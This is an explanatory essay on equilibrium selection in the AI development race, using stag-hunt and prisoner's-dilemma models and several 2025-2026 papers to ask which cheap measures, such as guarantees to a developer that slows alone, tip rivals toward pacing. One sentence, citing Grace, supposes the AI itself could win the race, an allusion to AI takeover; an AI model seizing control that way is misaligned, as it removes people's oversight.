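# Which Cheap Interventions Tip Competing AI Developers Toward Cooperation

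## Racing and restraint as a coordination problem

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that studies which of several stable outcomes a group will end up in, and what could move the group from one to another. It matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models, the *frontier developers*, may each be willing to slow down if their rivals do, but not otherwise. In that case, an all-out race and shared restraint could both persist, and something fairly small might determine which one occurs.

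*Racing* here means developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, regardless of the state of safety work. *Pacing* means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match, which is not the same as a complete halt. The term "pacing" became common in 2026. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed for pacing. It said that each company and each country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

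Four US companies lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI business. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Chinese developers are some months behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers this lag a smaller American advantage than having about nine times as much AI computing power. Governments compete with one another and can also change what companies stand to gain or lose. The number of developers may well grow, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, already writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

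### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each possible result. Payoffs need not be money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that they express one player's ranking of the results and can't be compared between players. The size of the gaps between a player's payoffs matters only when that player has to weigh probabilities.

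A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The outcome can still be bad for the players.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences. In a *stag hunt*, by contrast, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about a hunter who should stay at his post to help catch a deer but runs off after a passing hare.

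In *Evolution and the social contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) uses a rowing boat to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two people sit side by side with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each wants to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests. In the prisoner's dilemma, they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and both are very tired. Both would like to be on the far shore, but each would rather not row, no matter what the other does.

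A prisoner's dilemma can differ from a stag hunt by a single payoff. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 4 for defecting on a cooperator. Reducing the 4 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt.

Repetition can have the same effect. Skyrms supposes that after each round of that prisoner's dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, and that players either always defect or start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. Over the whole run, two copiers earn 7.5 each and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a copier, the defector earns 7 and the copier 4. A player now does better to copy against a copier and to defect against a defector, so the prospect of future rounds makes cooperation an equilibrium but does not guarantee it.

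### Two developers and a threshold of 5/7

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

If both developers pace, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 5, because the products and the dangers both arrive sooner. A developer that races while its rival paces gets 8, because it takes the market but is exposed to the risks of AI advancing faster than safety work. Its rival gets 0, because it has given up the lead without making anyone much safer. These figures are illustrative and are not based on any company's accounts.

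If B paces, A gets 10 from pacing and 8 from racing, so A should pace. If B races, A gets 0 from pacing and 5 from racing, so A should race. The same holds for B. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to pace, and also for both to race. An outcome where one paces and the other races is not an equilibrium, because each would do better by switching to match the other. Pacing together is the *payoff-dominant equilibrium*, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does.

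In Rousseau's story a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, but here racing pays 8 against a pacing rival and 5 against a racing one. Skyrms (2001) allows for this in *The Stag Hunt*, noting that a hare hunter may do better when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares, and that the tension between mutual benefit and personal risk remains. The game would stop being a stag hunt if racing alone paid more than joint restraint. If the 8 were a 12, for example, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the real race is a stag hunt is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the view that racing is each side's dominant strategy, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that racing and pacing are both equilibria when disaster risk is intermediate.

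What A should do depends on what it expects of B. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B's pacing. Then A can expect:

- from pacing, 10q + 0(1 − q) = 10q
- from racing, 8q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 3q

Pacing is at least as good as racing when 10q ≥ 5 + 3q, or q ≥ 5/7 (about 71%). This *belief threshold*, written q*, is the lowest probability of the rival pacing at which pacing is a developer's own best choice. A developer that puts the probability at 60% expects 6 from pacing and 6.8 from racing, so it races, even though it thinks its rival will probably pace and would much rather they both did. At 80%, it expects 8 from pacing and 7.4 from racing, so it paces.

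The 5/7 threshold depends on two possible losses. A developer that paces while its rival races gets 5 less than if it had also raced, and one that races while its rival paces gets 2 less than if it had also paced. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 5/(5 + 2). The equilibrium payoffs of 10 and 5 affect the threshold only through these losses, so even a large increase in the value of joint restraint leaves it unchanged if the payoff from racing alone rises by the same amount.

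### Why both may race anyway

The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting beliefs, or starting population shares, from which play moves to that equilibrium. The threshold of 5/7 separates the two basins. Racing's basin runs from 0 to 5/7 and pacing's from 5/7 to 1, so pacing's basin has a size of 2/7, or about 29%.

In the population version, many developers meet in pairs and gradually copy whichever strategy has had the higher payoff. If 60% of them pace, the average payoff is 6.8 for racers and 6 for pacers, so some pacers switch. At 50%, racers get 6.5 and pacers get 5. The gap has nearly doubled, so pacers switch faster. If 80% pace at the start, pacers do better than racers and their numbers grow. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the same result for a simpler stag hunt, in which a stag is worth 1 and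 a hare some fraction of that. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above that fraction and dies out if it is below.

With just two developers, expectations alone can lead to racing. If A doubts B, A races. B sees or anticipates this and races too, which confirms A's doubt, though neither has made a mistake. Racing is also easier to fall into than to escape. Two developers that trust each other completely will fall back into racing if their confidence drops by a little over 29 percentage points, while two with no trust need a gain of 71 points to stop.

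*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) tests whether players settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, a prediction it attributes to Luce and Raiffa, Schelling, and Harsanyi and Selten. It pools eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects, none of whom could talk to each other before choosing. In two of the eighteen versions of the game, no subject was still choosing stag by the eighth round.

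In their own experiment, students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts with different payoffs, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each time. In the main version, 61% of choices were stag in the first round and 51% in the last, but the trend differed between games. In the game where stag had the largest basin, 77%, its share rose from 84% to 97%. The running example's basin of 29% falls between those of two of the sixteen games. Stag fell from 44% to 10% in the one with a basin of 33%, but only from 60% to 50% in the one with a basin of 20%, so the size of the basin is only a rough guide to behaviour.

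When Dal Bó and colleagues gave other subjects a single game instead of sixteen at once, cooperation rose to high levels, even in a game where stag's basin was only 38%. Subjects apparently found it easier to settle on the better outcome when they faced only one decision.

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, reviewed ten experiments and describes a common pattern in which players first try for the better equilibrium, then drift to the safer one as the game is repeated. Silva also compares two games with basins of identical size. By round 75, half the choices in the first game were stag, against 88% in the second. Silva's explanation is that the better equilibrium beat the worse one by a wider margin in the second game. If that is right, the threshold calculation omits a factor that affects players' choices, and developers who see joint restraint as vastly better than a race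 may attempt it even when the odds don't strictly justify the risk.

These subjects were not running companies, and they played for only a few tens of dollars. Most were strangers who played without talking, whereas the heads of AI companies know each other and can talk. In that respect, cooperation was probably harder in the laboratory. But the laboratory also had no national rivalry, investors or hidden research to make cooperation harder, and the subjects still missed an outcome that all of them would have preferred.

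### What counts as a cheap intervention

Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, calls the selection of the worse equilibrium a *coordination failure* and analyses mechanisms for averting it. Some possible mechanisms are expensive or coercive. A government could ban racing, or it could guarantee a subsidy of more than 5 to any developer that paced alone, so that pacing became the better choice whatever the rival did. A group of governments could sign a treaty and enforce it with a penalty of more than 5 on any developer that raced. Each of these would eliminate the racing equilibrium.

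A *cheap intervention* is a measure whose cost is small beside the payoffs at stake, and which moves beliefs, timing or one payoff without making restraint compulsory. Racing remains possible and lawful, and it usually remains an equilibrium. In the running example:

- A credible signal that raises A's estimate of B's restraint from 65% to 75% changes A's best choice from racing to pacing. No payoff has moved.
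- If A can pace visibly and irrevocably before B decides, B no longer has to guess. It compares 10 with 8, and paces.
- Trimming the reward for racing against a pacing rival from 8 to 7 lowers the threshold from 71% to 62.5%.

"Cheap" here means cheap relative to the stakes. An inspection scheme with a large staff could qualify if participation were voluntary, but an order to stop training would not, even if it cost very little to issue.

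Such measures have limits. A signal that moves A's estimate from 20% to 30% achieves nothing by itself, because A would race at either estimate. In a prisoner's dilemma, no signal about the rival's intentions can help. Replacing 8 with 12 in the calculation that produced 5/7 gives 5/3, which is higher than any probability can be, so a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint.

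If the game is a stag hunt, though, a cheap intervention may only need to work temporarily. Skyrms describes a population of defectors in which a few newcomers recognise each other by a signal and cooperate only among themselves. They do better than the defectors, so cooperation spreads. If the signal later stops working, cooperation survives because nobody can gain by defecting when everyone else cooperates. By contrast, a subsidy that sustains cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has to be paid every time the game is played.

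## When racing and restraint are both stable

A cheap intervention can move developers from a racing equilibrium to a restrained one only if both exist. If AI seems safe enough, racing is each developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, and greater trust between them changes nothing. If AI seems dangerous enough, a developer may hold back even when a rival races, and no intervention is needed. Several models from 2025 and 2026 calculate the range of perceived risk between these two cases. The range exists in all of them, but its limits differ considerably.

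### The least danger that makes restraint stable

People who defend racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would like to stop and nobody can afford to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, tests that description with a one-round game. Two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Whoever builds first loses control of the system with probability p, a disaster worth −D to both sides. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser −W. The expected payoffs are then:

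- for a side that builds alone, (1 − p)W − pD
- for a side that abstains while the other builds, −(1 − p)W − pD
- for each side if both build, −pD, because each is equally likely to win and the two prizes cancel out

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if building alone has an expected value of at most 0, which is what each developer gets when both hold back. That requires pD ≥ (1 − p)W, or p ≥ W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the probability of disaster must be at least 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at least 1%.

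Racing remains an equilibrium throughout. If a rival builds, abstaining doesn't reduce the danger and gives up the prize, so building is the better response whenever p is below 1.

With the same payoffs, the belief threshold is (1 − p)W/(pD). If D is nine times W, a side that estimates the danger at 10% should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. At 12% it needs to be 81% confident, and at 20% only 44%. Coordination therefore becomes possible at 10% but stays fragile until the perceived danger is well above that.

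The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or block any later one, so only the winner's control over its system counts. It also assumes that both sides are equally likely to win and that losing is as bad as winning is good. Losing does not appear in the formula W/(W + D), and the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still makes restraint harder to reach. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the belief threshold at 20% danger would rise from 44% to 62%.

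Commenters objected to the values of W and D. One argued that W could exceed D, because victory might bring the use of vast resources across the universe, while the loss from disaster is limited to everyone's death. If W were twice D, restraint would require a 67% probability of disaster. The same commenter added that fast progress could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author doubted that government officials think this way, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

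The reader also suggested that a rival's victory might be tolerable if the rival shares most of one's values. A milder loss lowers the belief threshold and so favours restraint. But the author noted that when losing is less bad than winning is good, and the danger is very low, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this game *Deadlock*, and the two sides have nothing to coordinate on in it.

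Whether a race looks like Deadlock can depend on how far ahead the players look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two reckless players can expect 68 each times their chance of avoiding ruin. The reckless players therefore do worse once the risk of ruin passes about 13%. A company that judges itself by quarterly results could overlook this long-term difference.

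### A race between capability and safety

Real developers watch each other and keep adjusting their speed, rather than choosing once whether to build. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, build their September 2026 model around such choices. At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the *capability frontier* is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.

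A *safety threshold*, representing the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm can alter it. Disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It then arrives at some *hazard rate*, a probability per unit of time that stays level or rises as the frontier pulls further ahead. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Existing systems stay dangerous, so firms that have overshot the threshold still face the hazard during a pause, until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

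Each firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. If two firms race side by side, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. If they pace together at speed g, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β).

Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. Their Theorem 1 compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The theorem covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the current threshold.

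The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of pace. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing gets at least the payoff of a joint race, because it sets the frontier and a slower rival can only raise its profits. If the extra growth exceeds the hazard, a firm gains by breaking away, so permanent joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. If the firm slows down, it gives up growth while its rival keeps growing. But if it has a small lead, it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up, and both firms are safe in the meantime. Above the upper cutoff, this temporary safety is worth more to the firm than the growth it gives up, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

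Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1:

- Below an effective hazard of 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not, although the theorem does not exclude equilibria with some racing in them.

These hazards are high. With these parameters, when both firms race, each firm's profits grow by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. A constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within one unit of time, and a hazard of 1 means 63%. The danger required in the LessWrong post is far lower because the loss from disaster there can be many times the value of the prize, whereas these firms lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

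One example has an effective hazard of 0.9, near the top of the middle range. Two level firms that pace together from the threshold get 0.40 per unit of their starting profits, 16% more than the 0.345 they get if they race. A firm with a small lead that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. That loss of only 1.5% is enough to stop it from slowing down first. In a case like this, even modest compensation for the firm that slows down alone would change its decision.

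### What favours pacing

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs halve to 0.25 and 0.5. At a constant hazard of 0.4, only racing is stable before the change, and both racing and restraint are stable after it. A faster threshold also makes a race less dangerous, since the frontier pulls ahead more slowly, and this weakens the incentive for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first in their model, where the hazard rises at a steady or slowing rate. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the overshoot, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

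A higher hazard favours pacing more directly, because it lowers the value of a race without changing the value of staying on the threshold. Better evidence of an existing danger could have the same effect on firms that had underestimated it.

Patience helps if the hazard grows during a race, because the worst danger then comes late and a firm that cares about later profits has more to lose from it. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, patience does not change the cutoffs.

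Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms pace only if safety is not too far behind. Two equally advanced firms that have overshot the threshold must either race on or wait for safety to catch up, losing growth while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, meaning that future profits lose value very quickly, under the model's formulas they wait only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or about six weeks if a unit is a year. At a discount rate of 1.1, they would wait up to about five months. Developers who try to coordinate late may therefore fail even if they trust each other completely.

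In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the possible outcomes of a race depend on how much the firms trust each other. A firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one case, a rational firm would stop at once if its rival did. At low trust, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, immediate stopping and an endless race are both equilibria. At high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. So a race can have the payoffs of a stag hunt and still have only one outcome if the firms begin with too little trust.

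### Prizes, leads and laggards

Two papers from the research organisation RAND apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that the race can be a coordination game as well as a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

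Each country in the model develops AGI at a baseline speed or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and a country that keeps to the baseline speed against an accelerating rival wins 20% of the time. The gain is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, so keeping to the baseline becomes an equilibrium once c exceeds 18. To keep to the baseline, a country's confidence that its rival will do the same must be at least the gain divided by c, which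 is 90% when c is 20 and 50% when c is 36.

Root (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated decisions can help sustain cooperation.

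The problem changes again when one competitor has a lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would suit two self-interested states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. In the winner-takes-all version, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A win after pausing carries no risk of catastrophe.

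In this model, two equal states that both pause each keep a 50% chance of eventually winning. With low uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a paused rival raises that chance to 82%. Under the paper's formulas, racing is then the only equilibrium if C is below about 1.6, pausing is the only one if C is above about 8.9, and both are stable in between. With twice as much uncertainty, the range where both are stable runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, because a head start has less effect on who wins. Pausing becomes stable at a lower C, but the range in which a cheap intervention could matter is narrower.

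A large enough lead eliminates the range of costs in which racing and restraint are both stable. If the frontrunner would win 73% of contests in which both states did the same thing, that range runs from about 2.8 to 4.3. Above 79%, it disappears and is replaced by what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it. Reassurance does not help there, because the laggard already expects the frontrunner to pause, and that is why it races. If the model is also a fair guide to companies, confidence-building measures are more likely to work among closely matched developers than between a clear leader and a distant rival.

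| Model and example | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disaster nine times as bad as winning is good | Probability of disaster below 10% | 10% or more | Never, short of certain disaster |
| Abraham and colleagues, gain of 18 from accelerating alone | Shared cost below 18 | Above 18 | Never |
| Fudenberg and Koh, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Effective hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
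| Roussel and colleagues, equal states, winner takes all, low uncertainty | Cost of catastrophe below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |

The models differ on whether racing ever stops being an equilibrium because they differ on whether one side can reduce the danger alone. In the first two, a single racer exposes everyone to the full danger, so a rival that also races adds none. In the other two, a side that holds back alone can still reduce the danger, either by keeping the frontier at the safety threshold for a while or by winning safely in the end.

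However, firms may race even when the danger is great. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous.

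### When a small push does nothing

People who think the danger is small have no reason to expect much from the interventions that follow. If a developer accepts that disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but puts its probability at 2%, then building alone is worth 0.80W by the LessWrong post's formula. No promise from a rival will outweigh that, and a penalty large enough to cancel it would not be cheap. At 9%, building alone is worth 0.10W, so a penalty of a tenth of the prize would make restraint an equilibrium. Small changes in payoffs can therefore matter above the threshold and just below it, but not far below it.

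Others accept that the danger is serious but think losing a lead would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up. He considered any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence "extremely unstable" because breaking out of it would be so easy and rewarding. Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong post also quotes, wrote in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash argued that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, already amounts to using it, and that a rival that built one in secret would leave no time to retaliate.

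The post's answer to Ash is that 50% is the right threshold only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. That doesn't address the secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh's model helps show why secrecy matters so much. Racing and restraint are both stable over a range of width (1 − g)β, which exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 in the worked example, the range grows from 0.5–1 to 0.1–1. Stronger rivalry makes a joint race less attractive, which makes joint pacing easier to sustain.

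This works because each firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once, so breaking away brings no lasting lead. The model also has no point at which one firm wins. Aschenbrenner and Ash have in mind a race that can be won and in which rivals respond late. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden development makes pacing harder to sustain. Much of the disagreement over which game developers are playing is about whether rivals could detect a breakout and respond in time.

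Pausing while a rival races is a mistake in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, which makes another common objection weaker than it looks. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the think tank would have to argue that the United States should race even if China paused.

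The fact that developers are racing doesn't show which game they are in, since racing is an equilibrium in both. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that every city is hurrying doesn't show that hurrying is wise, even for a selfish city. Grace also wrote in *Time* in 2023 that the winner of this race may be the AI itself.

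The developers' stated preferences give some support to the stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither answer was binding, and a developer that intended to race regardless could have said the same.

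The evidence points the other way for governments. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing does them more good than harm. The paper predicts that this will change as perceptions of the danger rise. One reader disputed that there are two racers, arguing that China cares more about spreading cheap models through its industry than about reaching superintelligence first.

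In most of these models, both players have the same estimate of the danger, but real developers' estimates differ. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Restraint is an equilibrium only if each developer's estimate passes that developer's threshold. Suppose two developers both consider disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the danger at 20% and the other at 3%. The first would hold back if it could trust the second to do the same, but the second would race whatever its rival did. Assurances about the first developer's intentions would not change that, though evidence that raised the second's estimate of the danger might.

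## Protecting the developer that slows down alone

The worst outcome for a developer that wants to slow down is to do so while its rival races. In the two-developer example, its payoff is then 0, compared with 5 if both race. A measure that raises the payoff for slowing down alone can change a developer's choice without changing any other payoff. If the measure works, no developer ends up slowing down alone.

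### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* in 1988 as a way to predict which of two equilibria players will reach. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. If developer A thinks the other developer is equally likely to pace or race, it expects 5 from pacing and 6.5 from racing. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, although pacing together is payoff-dominant.

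The belief threshold of 5/7 depends on the loss from pacing against a racer, *a* (5 here), and the loss from racing against a pacer, *b* (2 here). If the rival paces with probability *q*, pacing is at least as good as racing when *qb* ≥ (1 − *q*)*a*, or *q* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *b*). Pacing becomes risk-dominant when *a* falls below *b*, because the threshold is then less than one half.

### A promise that costs nothing if it works

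Suppose that a government or a private fund promises 4 to any developer that paces while its rival races. The payoffs become:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 10, 10 | 4, 8 |
| A races | 8, 4 | 5, 5 |

The loss from pacing against a racer falls from 5 to 1, and the belief threshold falls from 5/7 to 1/3. A developer that sees only a 40% chance of its rival pacing now expects 6.4 from pacing and 6.2 from racing, so it paces. If both developers pace, the sponsor pays nothing.

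Other ways of reaching the same threshold require larger payments or penalties. A sponsor that rewarded joint restraint would have to add 8 to each developer's payoff of 10, and it would owe both developers the money whenever the policy succeeded. A penalty on racing alone would also have to be 8, twice the size of the promise.

Any promise above 3 makes pacing risk-dominant, and one above 5 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. Keeping the promise below 5 gives a developer no incentive to fall behind on purpose and collect, because if it is certain its rival will race, it still prefers to race. If both developers know about the promise, it also affects their beliefs, since each can see that the other needs less reassurance too. Deposit insurance works similarly, because savers who trust the guarantee have no reason to join a run on the bank, so the guarantee can stop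 a run without paying out.

The promise does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer got 12 instead of 8 for racing against a pacer, a promise of 6 would make it worthwhile for one developer to pace while the other kept racing, and the sponsor would owe the 6.

### When developers read the danger slightly differently

Developers have no particular reason to think their rivals are tossing a coin, so risk dominance may look arbitrary. A stronger argument for it comes from *global games*, in which the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. For games with two players and two actions, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that players must choose the risk-dominant action as this uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

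Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with an investment game, which works equally well if pacing replaces investing. A player that races gets 0. A player that paces gets θ if the other also paces and θ − 1 if the other races. If both players knew θ exactly, they would race when it was below 0 and pace when it was above 1. Between 0 and 1, both racing and both pacing would be equilibria. But each player sees only its own reading of θ, which contains a small random error.

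Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. A player whose reading is below 0 races, because it expects pacing to have negative value even if the other player paces. A player with a reading of 0.1 sees a 24% chance that the other player's reading is below 0, so pacing is worth at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, and this player races too. The same reasoning applies to every reading up to about 0.15. Once both players understand that, anyone with a reading up to about 0.25 should race, then anyone up to 0.31, then 0.36, and the boundary keeps rising towards 0.5.

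The same argument can be run downwards from 1, where pacing is the better choice whatever the other player does, and it also stops at 0.5. A player whose reading is exactly 0.5 thinks the other player's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the coin-toss belief follows from the reasoning and doesn't have to be assumed. Between 0 and 0.5, joint pacing would be an equilibrium if the players knew θ exactly, but a small doubt about each other's reading is enough to remove it.

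Few boards of directors would follow such a chain of reasoning, and it gets longer as the readings become more accurate. With an error of 0.01, the first step reaches only about 0.03. Morris and Shin reply that players can end up in the same place without this reasoning if they treat the other side's behaviour as wholly unknown. With many players, that means treating every share of pacers, from none to all, as equally likely.

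### How much danger makes restraint risk-dominant

In the one-round disaster model, with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the probability of disaster, p, reaches 10%. A side that holds back while the other builds does worse by 1 − p than if it had also built. A side that builds while the other holds back does worse by 10p − 1 than if it had also held back. The second loss exceeds the first only when p is above 2/11, or about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, both sides could hold back if they trusted each other, but they would both build if they had no idea what to expect.

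A guarantee is most useful in this range. Suppose a side that holds back and loses receives 0.5 if no disaster occurs. Restraint is then risk-dominant when the danger is above 14%, and when the danger is 12%, the confidence a side needs in its rival falls from 81% to 69%. But this kind of guarantee can't move the 10% limit, because it doesn't change what a side gains by building alone.

Uncertainty about the danger works against restraint in this model. A side that puts the danger below 10% builds whatever its rival does. A side with a slightly higher estimate then builds because it fears its rival will, and this doubt spreads building to estimates of up to 18%. Restraint doesn't spread down from high estimates in the same way, because holding back against a rival that builds is never the better choice unless disaster is certain. Two sides can therefore both build even when each puts the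 danger at 40%. In theory, a guarantee could start restraint spreading even if it applied only to extreme cases. If a side that held back at a danger above 50% could count on slightly more than 1 in compensation, it would hold back there whatever its rival did, and restraint could then spread down to 18%.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar gap between what is best for everyone and what competitors choose. In its model, teams race through a fixed number of development rounds to win a large prize. A team that skips safety work moves s times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Other teams copy the successful ones.

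If the prize is close and much larger than the income from one round, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. Safe development is risk-dominant only above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the teams would be better off developing safely, but imitation leads most of them to develop unsafely. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can beat the rest.

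The payoffs in the two-team version imply that joint safety is an equilibrium only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. From 33% to 67%, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. A guarantee to compensate the safe team if it loses could therefore lead teams to choose safety only in the top part of that band, from 67% to 78%. At a risk of 70%, for example, a team without the guarantee would need to be 82% sure that its rival was developing safely before it did the same.

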